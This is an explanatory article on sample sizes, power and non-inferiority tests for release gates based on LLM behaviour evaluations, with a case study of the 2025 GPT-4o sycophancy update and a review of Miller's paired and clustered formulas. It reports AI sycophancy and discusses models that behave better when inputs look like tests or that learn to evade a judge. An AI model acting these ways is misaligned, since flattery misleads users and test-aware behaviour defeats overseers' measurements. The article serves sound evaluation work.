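# Minimum detectable effects and sample planning for release decisions based on LLM behaviour evaluations

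## Release gates, statistical power and the minimum detectable effect

Before releasing a large language model, developers check how it behaves as well as what it can do. A model may flatter its users, give dangerous instructions or lie about its own work. Few models avoid such behaviour entirely, so developers usually need to know how often the new model does it, and whether it does it more often than the model now in use. To find out, they give the model a set of prompts and count the responses that show the behaviour. The *behaviour rate* is the share of responses, in a stated set of situations, that show it. Often a second language model, the *judge*, scores the responses.

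A *release gate* is a rule for which results allow a release and which block it. The developer sets the rule before seeing any results. Some gates set a ceiling, such as harmful answers to at most 1% of prompts. Others compare the new model with the old one and block the release if the behaviour has become more common. The comparison takes more data because chance affects both measurements.

A gate can block a model that is no worse than its predecessor (a wrongful block) or pass one that is worse (a wrongful release). A wrongful block wastes the developer's time and money, and it deprives users of whatever was better about the new model, which may include its safety in other respects. A wrongful release harms users and anyone their conversations affect. If a model shows the unwanted behaviour in 7% of the relevant conversations and its predecessor showed it in 5%, the new model produces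 20,000 more cases per million such conversations.

### The smallest change an evaluation can detect

Suppose the old model's behaviour rate is 5%, a rise to 7% matters, and the developer draws 500 prompts for each model. The old model should show the behaviour about 25 times, but another 500 prompts from the same source might easily give 20 or 30. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to handle this variation, which is to treat the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on all of them.

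The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. Let a response count as 1 if it shows the behaviour and as 0 if it does not. When the true rate is p, a single response has variance p(1 − p), and the share over n responses has the standard error

√[p(1 − p) / n].

For a rate of 5% and 500 prompts this comes to just under one percentage point. A comparison combines two such errors. If the models answer separate sets of prompts, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

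SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n},

where p₁ is the old model's rate, p₂ the new model's, and n the number of prompts for each. With 5%, 7% and 500 prompts, SE is 1.5 points. The 2-point rise that matters is only a third larger than the typical error in measuring it.

A test therefore needs a threshold, which depends on the *significance level*, α, the probability that the test signals a rise when there is none. At a level of 5%, the test signals a rise when the measured rise exceeds 1.645 standard errors, a multiple written as z_α. The test is one-sided because only a worsening can block the release. A two-sided test, which also detects improvements, would put the threshold at 1.96 standard errors and need about 27% more prompts.

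If the old model shows the behaviour 25 times in 500, the new model has to show it at least 38 times in 500 for the test to detect an increase. A model with a true rate of 7%, which is worse by the amount that matters, shows it 35 times on average, so its typical result falls below the threshold.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when that change is real. Planners usually want 80%. The *minimum detectable effect*, or MDE, is the smallest true change that a test of a given size detects with that power. Its formula takes a few lines to derive. The test signals when the measured rise exceeds z_α × SE. If the true rise is δ, the measured rise scatters around δ, and in 80% of repetitions it lands above δ − z_β × SE, where z_β is 0.842. Power is exactly 80% when these two values coincide, so that δ − z_β × SE = z_α × SE, or

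δ = (z_α + z_β) × SE.

That δ is the MDE. Writing out SE and solving for n gives the sample size:

n per model = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

The number of prompts needed per model is the squared sum of the two z values, multiplied by the combined variance of one response from each model and divided by the square of δ, the change that matters. In the example, (1.645 + 0.842)² is 6.18, the variances 0.0475 and 0.0651 add up to 0.1126, and δ² is 0.0004, so the developer needs about 1,740 prompts per model.

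With only 500 questions, solving the same formula for the effect size gives an MDE of 4 percentage points. The evaluation can reliably detect a rise from 5% to 9%, but it detects a rise from 5% to 7% only about 38% of the time. Miller recommends this calculation when the number of questions is already fixed, to decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per model (one-sided 5% level, 80% power) |
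|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 |
| 5% | 6% | 6,420 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,740 |
| 5% | 9% | 500 |
| 50% | 52% | 7,720 |

Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, because the change is squared in the formula. The rows that start at 5% show this. The other rows help in choosing what to measure. A 2-point rise is much harder to detect when the behaviour is common, since responses then vary more. But the most serious behaviours tend to be rare, and for rare behaviours a developer is more likely to worry about a doubling than about a rise of a fixed number of points. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes ten times as many prompts as detecting a doubling from 1%.

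The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that breaks down when the behaviour turns up only a handful of times or never. It is too optimistic if many of the prompts are variants of one another, and usually too pessimistic for a *paired design*, in which both models answer the same prompts and the analyst compares their results prompt by prompt. In a paired design, the information about the difference between the models comes from the prompts on which they get different verdicts. The share of such prompts is the *discordance rate*.

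### Two gates with opposite burdens of proof

Sample size determines how likely a test is to detect a change, but it doesn't determine what should happen when the test detects none. Release gates differ on this.

One common gate uses a *difference test*, which blocks a release only if the measured worsening is statistically significant. The alternative is a *non-inferiority test*, which allows a release only if the data rule out a worsening larger than the *margin*, the most the gate's owner will accept. In practice, the analyst adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured worsening and passes the model if the total is below the margin. This shifts the burden of proof from those who would stop the release to the developer, who must show that any worsening is within the margin.

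With 500 prompts per model and a margin of 2 points, the difference test passes a model with a real 2-point rise about 62% of the time. The non-inferiority test passes it only 5% of the time, but also blocks an unchanged model about 58% of the time. If the old and new models each show the behaviour 25 times, the new model fails the non-inferiority test because the upper limit on the rise is 2.3 points, which exceeds the margin. It needs 23 cases or fewer to pass.

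An unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing if each model is tested on about 1,470 prompts. This figure comes from the formula above, with both rates set to 5% and the margin in place of δ.

A gate's *operating characteristic* is the probability that it passes a model, plotted against the model's true behaviour rate or the true change in that rate. It is the most useful single description of a gate because it shows both error rates and anyone can compute it before the evaluation runs. The table gives a few points on the curves for the two gates, with an old rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points.

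| True change | Difference test, 500 prompts | Difference test, 1,740 prompts | Non-inferiority test, 500 prompts | Non-inferiority test, 1,740 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% pass | 95% | 42% | 86% |
| +1 point | 83% | 64% | 17% | 36% |
| +2 points | 62% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| +3 points | 39% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| +4 points | 20% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

One figure in each column stays the same as the sample grows. The difference test holds wrongful blocks of an unchanged model at 5%, while the non-inferiority test holds wrongful releases at the margin to 5%. In each case, the rate of the other error depends on how uncertain the evaluation is. The textbook names for the two errors cause confusion in discussions of gates because their meaning depends on the test. A Type I error is the one that the significance level controls, which is a wrongful block under a difference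 test and a wrongful release under a non-inferiority test. "A 5% error rate" can therefore describe two gates with nearly opposite consequences.

The choice of rule therefore determines whom a small sample harms. Under the difference test it harms users, because worse models get through, while under the non-inferiority test it harms the developer, because models that were fine are delayed. Cutting the evaluation from 500 prompts to 200 raises the chance that a model with the 2-point rise passes the difference test from 62% to about 79%, so a developer who tests less gets more releases. Under the non-inferiority test, the same cut lowers an unchanged model's chance of passing from 42% to 23%, so the developer has a reason to pay for more prompts.

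The difference test is still useful for finding large regressions, and with 1,740 prompts it works well for detecting rises of 3 points or more. However, it makes no allowance for a tolerable change. At 100,000 prompts per model, it would block a rise of 0.3 points about nine times in ten, though the developer may consider such a rise trivial. The non-inferiority test avoids this problem, but it requires someone to write down how much worse is acceptable, a judgement that no calculation can settle and few organisations will want to publish.

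The margin can also let small increases accumulate. Suppose each update raises the rate by 1 point, which is within the margin, and the developer compares each new model only with the one just before it. With a large enough sample, every update correctly passes, but after five updates the behaviour is twice as common as at the start. Also comparing each new model with a fixed older one guards against this drift.

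When a gate requires a pass on several behaviours, an unchanged model can easily fail by chance. If it faces ten independent difference tests, each at the 5% level, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. With ten independent non-inferiority tests at 80% power each, it passes all ten about 11% of the time. Raising that overall pass rate to 80% requires about 98% power per test, which in the running example means about 3,250 prompts per model for each behaviour. A developer who plans each test separately but requires a pass on all of them will find that few models pass, and will be tempted to make exceptions.

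### Errors that more prompts do not remove

The calculations so far assume that the scoring is accurate. Some scoring faults only make an evaluation less sensitive, and the developer can compensate by paying for more prompts, though this is expensive. Suppose the judge misses a fifth of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the clean responses, for both models alike. True rates of 5% and 7% then appear as 5.9% and 7.5%, the gap shrinks from 2 points to under 1.6, and the developer needs about 3,160 prompts per model instead of 1,740.

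A *confound* is a factor other than the behaviour being measured that changes the score, such as the answer format or the model's recognition that it is being tested. Confounds are most dangerous when they affect one model more than the other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that a model's behaviour may shift when cues in the input suggest an evaluation, and that a model may register such cues without mentioning them.

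Suppose the new model behaves better on prompts that look like tests, while the old model does not. The new model's rate is 7% in ordinary use but 5% in the evaluation. The difference test now passes it 95% of the time at every sample size. The stricter non-inferiority test passes it 42% of the time at 500 prompts, 86% at 1,740 and more than 99% at 5,000. A larger sample makes the stricter test worse here because it reduces the sampling error but not the 2-point bias, so the estimate gets more precise around the wrong rate.

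A *confound test* is an experiment that varies or removes one named confound and measures how far the score moves. For answer format, the evaluator might put the same questions to both models in two formats. The gate's owner then looks at the *measured residual*, which is the difference that remains, with its interval, after the evaluator has removed the confound or held it fixed. Suppose the new model first scored 3 points worse, but with the format held fixed its failure rate is only 1 point higher, at 6% rather than 5%. With 1,740 prompts per model, the 90% interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points. Most of the apparent worsening came from the format, but the model still fails a non-inferiority gate with a 2-point margin because the data are compatible with a rise of 2.3 points.

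Confound tests need their own sample-size calculation. To learn how much the format changes the gap between two models, the evaluator has to measure four rates instead of two. The variances of all four add up, so the same precision takes roughly twice as many prompts in each of the four conditions. An underpowered confound test that finds "no significant effect of format" may have missed a real effect, just as an underpowered difference test may miss a real difference between models.

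It also helps to know the *noise floor*, which is how much a measurement varies when nothing about the model or the input has changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs still vary after the evaluator turns off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, for instance because of how a provider groups requests into batches. Comparing repeated runs of the old model shows how large a difference can arise when nothing has changed, and no gate should treat a smaller difference as a change in behaviour.

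An evaluator can influence the outcome, often unintentionally, through the choice of prompts, judge, margin and confounds to test. For example, the difference test passes the 2-point rise 62% of the time on a single set of 500 prompts. If a team runs the test on three independent sets of that size and can decide afterwards which one counts, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. Collecting more prompts after each disappointing result and stopping at a favourable one has a similar effect, unless the plan accounts for the repeated looks.

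*Preregistration* closes off these routes. It is a dated public record of the hypotheses, measures, sample size and decision rule, made before the evaluator sees the outcome data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations but defines it more loosely. Under its definition, researchers agree on the approach and objectives before they collect data, and review draft reports of the results before they start work with the model. Such an agreement can help a team keep to its plan, but outsiders need a public record to check whether the developer passed the model under the rule it started with.

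### Official guidance

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose systemic risk. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In Appendix 3.1, signatories undertake to conduct model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which comprises internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Only the glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes", measuring statistical power and "controlling for confounding variables", and it offers them as examples of how a developer may show internal validity, not as requirements. Neither the appendix nor the glossary names a power level. The lighter evaluations that developers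 run at intervals over a model's life need not meet Appendix 3.

The Code comes closest to a release gate in Appendix 2.2, which lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" and skip independent external evaluation. Among other conditions, the model's benchmark scores must be no higher than those of a safe reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". Samwald and colleagues add that developers must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This margin guards against uncertainty, whereas the margin in a non-inferiority test is how much worse the new model is allowed to be. If the developer widens the safety margin for smaller samples, the condition works much like a non-inferiority test. If the margin is instead small and fixed, a worse model can pass more easily on a small benchmark, as with a difference test.

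The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026. The draft was open for comment until 31 March and presented its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network's guide of July 2026 builds on that draft and is more definite about sample size, recommending that evaluators use power analysis where possible to choose how many test items to run. But the guide mainly covers capability tests and expressly excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NIST's later draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened for comment in November, covers how much AI systems help people with a task, not how often a model misbehaves.

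## The GPT-4o sycophancy release of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. The company published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well on the company's formal checks, but none of them tracked sycophancy.

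### The update and the checks it passed

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

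Before a launch, OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harms caused by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
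| A/B test (some users get the new model) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model "feels" right in use | Some testers found it slightly off |

The safety result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred this candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

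Accounts of the testers' warnings differ. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, part of the company had identified the problem before the release. In both accounts, managers had to choose between good numbers and a subjective objection. They launched the model because users had responded well, and OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

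The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began rolling ChatGPT back to a version from late March. The full rollback took about 24 hours. The March version was not a clean baseline, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

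### Why more data would not have stopped the release

Sycophancy was not among the behaviours that could block a launch. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. Even the company's tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough", which is a criticism of what they covered. Ten times as many prompts of the same kinds would have made the model's maths and coding scores more precise, but would not have measured sycophancy.

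The A/B test had a different fault: it measured approval, and people approve of flattery as well as useful answers. Thumbs ratings were both a reward signal in training and a metric in the test, so the test partly measured whether training had met its own target. A larger test would have strengthened the case for release. For example, if users preferred the new model in 52% of side-by-side comparisons, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that preference about 35% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and about 99% of the time with 10,000.

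A larger A/B test might still have helped by accident, because it would have included more of ChatGPT's most vocal users, who complained as soon as the update reached them. But written complaints are a different measure from ratings, and OpenAI would have needed someone to read the complaints and a rule for acting on them.

OpenAI asked experienced staff for their impressions of the model without deciding beforehand how it would respond to negative impressions. It therefore weighed the testers' objections against the metrics when everyone could already see that the metrics were good. Adding testers would not have settled how much their opinions counted. Letting any single tester block a launch would go too far, because people also dislike harmless changes in style. A workable rule might be to run a targeted evaluation if at least two testers object, and to hold the launch until the result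 is in.

OpenAI's announced changes address all three faults. In May 2025 the company said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
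- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These commitments give OpenAI grounds for blocking a model like the April update. They are not yet a release gate, because they include no threshold, margin or sample size, and no number of bad impressions that would be enough to block a release.

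### Planning the missing gate

A power calculation requires a behaviour rate, so the gate's owner must first define which responses count as sycophantic. OpenAI said the April model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A judge needs written criteria for each of these behaviours, and a model can get worse on one while improving on another.

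Researchers often choose something easier to count. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The user then challenges the answer, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong one, which gives a clear yes or no for each question. However, if this test had been used to decide whether to release the April update, it could easily have missed the problem at any sample size. The models are told to give only a concise answer, which leaves almost no room for praise, and a model can keep its factual answers when challenged but still call a poor business plan brilliant.

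Even with a settled definition, the wording of the test affects the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the sycophancy benchmark SycEval, found that models' tendency to give in changed with the position of an instruction about output format. It also found that much of a gap attributed in SycEval to the timing of the user's challenge came from whether the challenge named a particular answer. Such details can decide which of two models looks more sycophantic, so the gate's owner has to specify them along with the definition.

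With the outcome chosen, the sample size depends on the rates. OpenAI published relevant figures in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the new model, gives sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. The card does not define the scale or report a sample size or interval. However, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the launch announcement, describes the result as a fall in sycophantic replies "from 14.5% to less than 6%" on prompts designed to elicit them, so it is reasonable to read the scores as rates of sycophantic replies.

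On that reading, the unpaired formula gives only about 125 prompts per model for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The variances are 0.124 for GPT-4o and 0.049 for gpt-5-main, which sum to 0.173. The difference between the models is 0.093, and its square is 0.00865. The sample size is 0.173 multiplied by 6.18 and divided by 0.00865.

The calculation assumes that the published scores are the true rates, that the prompts are independent draws from one source, and that the judge is equally accurate for both models. It also treats each response as either sycophantic or not. If the judge instead graded each response between 0 and 1, 125 prompts would still be enough, because graded scores never vary more than yes-or-no scores with the same average. But it would be harder to say what a difference of 0.093 meant for users.

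The assumption of an equally accurate judge is the most doubtful. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same judge, or a similar one, scored the evaluation, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the judge detects, and its true rate could be higher than 5.2%. Adding prompts would not reveal this, but having people rate a sample of responses could.

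The larger problem with using 125 prompts for a gate is that the number is based on a 9.3-point difference, far larger than the changes a gate should be able to detect. That difference was also an improvement, whereas a gate is meant to catch a worsening. Detecting a 2-point rise would require a very different number of prompts.

| Rates compared | Difference | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% and 5.2% (GPT-4o and gpt-5-main) | 9.3 points | 125 |
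| 5.2% and 7.2% | 2 points | 1,800 |
| 14.5% and 16.5% | 2 points | 4,050 |

If the old model's rate is 14.5%, a difference test with 125 prompts per model detects a rise to 16.5% only about 11% of the time. It reaches 80% power only when the new rate is about 27%. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs about 3,830 prompts per model to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing.

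It is unknown whether 125 prompts would have been enough to detect the change in sycophancy in the April update, because OpenAI has published no score for the withdrawn version of GPT-4o or the one before it. The score of 0.145 is for the version that was current in August 2025. Users noticed the change within two days, which suggests that it was large, but complaints about the most absurd replies are weak evidence of the average rate.

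The late-March version was the natural baseline, but a release gate that tested only whether the update was more sycophantic than that version would have let through any sycophancy already present in it. A maximum sycophancy rate, or a comparison with an older model that the company considered acceptable, would have avoided this.

Prompts designed to elicit sycophancy are useful for a release gate because they make the behaviour common enough to measure. OpenAI found in early A/B tests on real traffic that gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users, but it did not publish the underlying rates. If 1% of GPT-4o's ordinary replies were sycophantic, detecting a 69% fall would take about 1,690 replies per model. However, the rate on targeted prompts does not show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy, so a 2-point margin on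 that rate cannot be translated directly into harm.

OpenAI could probably have tested enough prompts, since even 4,050 per model are few for a company whose chatbot then had 500 million weekly users. Agreeing on which responses count as sycophantic is harder. When OpenAI later asked clinicians to judge responses in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

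### Sycophancy and launch decisions since then

OpenAI came closest to describing a sycophancy gate when it launched GPT-5. It said that four new optional personalities for ChatGPT met or exceeded "our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy", but did not say what the bar was. It did acknowledge that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. A less sycophantic model may therefore lose an A/B test, which is a good reason to block any release that misses the bar, whatever its A/B results.

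Later in August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that, according to OpenAI, internal tests showed no increase in flattery. The warmer model used phrases such as "good question" more often, so the meaning of this result depends on whether the judge counted such phrases as flattery and on the size of the test.

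In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. These overlap with the harms of a sycophantic model, but the announcement did not name sycophancy. The tests are large enough to be useful in release decisions. The updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. With 1,000 conversations per model and a baseline of 97%, a test for a difference between two models has an MDE of about 2 percentage points.

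Even when a developer tests for a behaviour, a bad result may not stop the release. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no section on sycophancy. It reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on offline tests for self-harm and disallowed sexual content, but OpenAI released it anyway. On sexual content, the company pointed to separate safeguards in ChatGPT. On self-harm, it cited online experiments in which it had seen no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave evidence from real use more weight than a warning from before the launch. This time the online evidence concerned the harmful behaviour itself, which makes it much more relevant than users' approval, but OpenAI did not report the smallest increase the experiments could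 have detected.

OpenAI has also begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus still repeated OpenAI's August 2025 sycophancy figures in *Egy korszak véget ér* in October 2026. None of the OpenAI documents discussed here gives a maximum sycophancy rate, a margin or a sample size, so outsiders cannot work out how likely the company's current launch process is to stop another update like the one in April 2025.

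## Two models on the same questions: Anthropic's 2024 sample-size formula

The unpaired formula gives an estimate of about 4,050 prompts per model to detect a 2-point rise in sycophancy. It ignores the precision gained by testing both models on the same prompts and the precision lost when prompts are variants of one another. In 2024 Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published a sample-size formula that can account for both effects, and for asking each question several times. The underlying statistical methods are decades old, and Chandrahas (2026) has since packaged many of them in *evalci*, a free software library.

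Miller wrote about capability tests, where a score of 1 means a correct answer. The same formulas apply to a behaviour rate if a score of 1 means the response shows the behaviour.

### Why the same questions give a sharper comparison

Suppose the old model scores A on a randomly drawn question and the new model scores B. Write a and b for the amounts by which these scores differ from each model's average. The difference A − B then deviates from its own average by a − b, whose square is a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over all questions gives

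Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the two models tend to score high on the same questions and low on the others. If the models answer separate sets of questions, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the unpaired one.

Miller splits each score into the model's average over many attempts at that question (x) and a random part that changes with each answer. Pairing does not reduce the random parts, because they are unrelated between the two models. The two models' averages, however, usually rise and fall together across questions. For example, both models probably flatter more when a user proudly shares a poor business plan than when a user asks for a train time, and pairing removes that shared effect.

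Pairing saves more prompts when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. This is about half the variance that the unpaired formula gives, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. For a rise from 5% to 7%, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the combined variance from 0.1126 to 0.0570 and the number of prompts from 1,740 to about 880. Wang measured only tests with right and wrong answers, so a developer should check the correlation on its own behaviour data before planning to use fewer prompts. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is more direct to plan from the discordance rate, which is the share of prompts on which the two models receive different verdicts.

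Miller's illustration contains an arithmetic error that affects later numbers. In it, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12. Their correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24. Miller says that pairing lowers the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. But the paired variance is 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so pairing halves it. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third.

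### Why related questions count for less

Many evaluations contain groups of related questions. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, and a safety test may include ten wordings of one harmful request. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, and a model that complies with one wording of a request tends to comply with the others. Ten related questions therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

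Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, where s_ic is the score on question i in group c, s̄ is the average score, and SE is the ordinary standard error:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

For every pair of questions in the same group, the triple sum multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds up the products. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If all scores within a group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

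Miller computed the correction for three public tests, using Anthropic models. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the correction shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |
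| MGSM (maths problems, each in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but because its questions are clustered, it measures a model's score only as precisely as if it had about a third as many. Correcting for clustering can also change a conclusion. In Miller's fictional comparison of two models, one leads by 2.7 points on MGSM. If all 2,500 questions were independent, that lead would be 2.1 standard errors, which is significant even without pairing. Accounting for clustering makes the standard error 1.7 points even with pairing, so the lead is not significant.

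For planning, survey statisticians use a simpler expression, the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. The required number of questions rises by this factor. If a developer writes 50 scenarios, rewords each ten times and finds a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the 500 prompts are worth about 91 independent ones.

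Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier data can predict this loss. A small maths model repeatedly answered sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of each problem template. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. At that level, doubling the variants per template from five to ten narrows the spread by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the correlation within a code repository was about 0.04, so concentrating the tasks in a few repositories caused a much smaller loss.

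Qiu's predictions were typically within a few percent of the measured spread when adjusted for the small number of templates and repositories available. Without that adjustment, they were off by 13–35%.

In a comparison of two models, what counts is how the *differences* between them vary within groups. Writing d_ic for the difference on question i in group c, and d̄ for its average, Miller's paired version comes to

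SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) × √{Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̄)]²}.

If a scenario affects both models' scores equally, its effect cancels out in the difference between them. However, an update may make a model worse in only a few kinds of situation, and then the differences cluster strongly. A developer planning a release gate should therefore estimate ρ from the score differences between earlier versions of its model, because a single model's scores can give a misleading value.

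### The formula, and why repeated answers soon stop helping

Miller's sample-size formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the difference to be detected. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores on each question, which equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's scores across repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers drawn from each model per question. For grouped questions, Miller gives clustered versions of the three variances that fit into the same formula.

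The test is two-sided, so a gate that blocks only a worsening can use z_α instead of z_{α/2}. Solving for δ gives the MDE:

δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n].

Miller's worked example has 198 questions, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, so the z values add up to 2.80. The variance between questions, ω², is 1/9, and the variance between answers is 1/6 for each model. With one answer per question, the variance terms add up to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.444. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.74 points, and multiplying by 2.80 gives an MDE of 13.27 points. Ten answers per question reduce each 1/6 to 1/60, so the sum falls to 0.144, the standard error to 2.70 points and the MDE to 7.57 points. Miller reports the MDEs as 13.2% and 7.5%, apparently truncating instead of rounding.

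| Answers per question from each model | MDE with 198 questions | MDE if the extra answers went to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Repeating questions reduces only the part of the variance that comes from answers. In the example, that part is 1/3 with one answer per question, 1/9 with three and 1/30 with ten. The variance between questions stays at 1/9, so even unlimited repeats would leave an MDE of 6.6 points, whereas adding new questions reduces both parts.

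The value of 1/9 comes from the error described above. With the correct value of 1/12, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, with a floor of 5.7. The error also affects Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The corrected figure is about 730, but both figures apply only if answers to the same question don't vary. With one sampled answer per question and the answer variance from the example, the evaluator would need about 3,600 questions.

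The value of repeating prompts depends on how bad responses are spread across them. A behaviour rate of 5% might mean that every prompt has a 5% chance of producing a bad response, in which case a second answer to an old prompt is as informative as an answer to a new one. It might also mean that 5% of prompts always produce a bad response and the rest never do, in which case repeats add nothing. The developer cannot distinguish these cases with only one answer per prompt, and so needs a pilot with at least two answers to some of the prompts.

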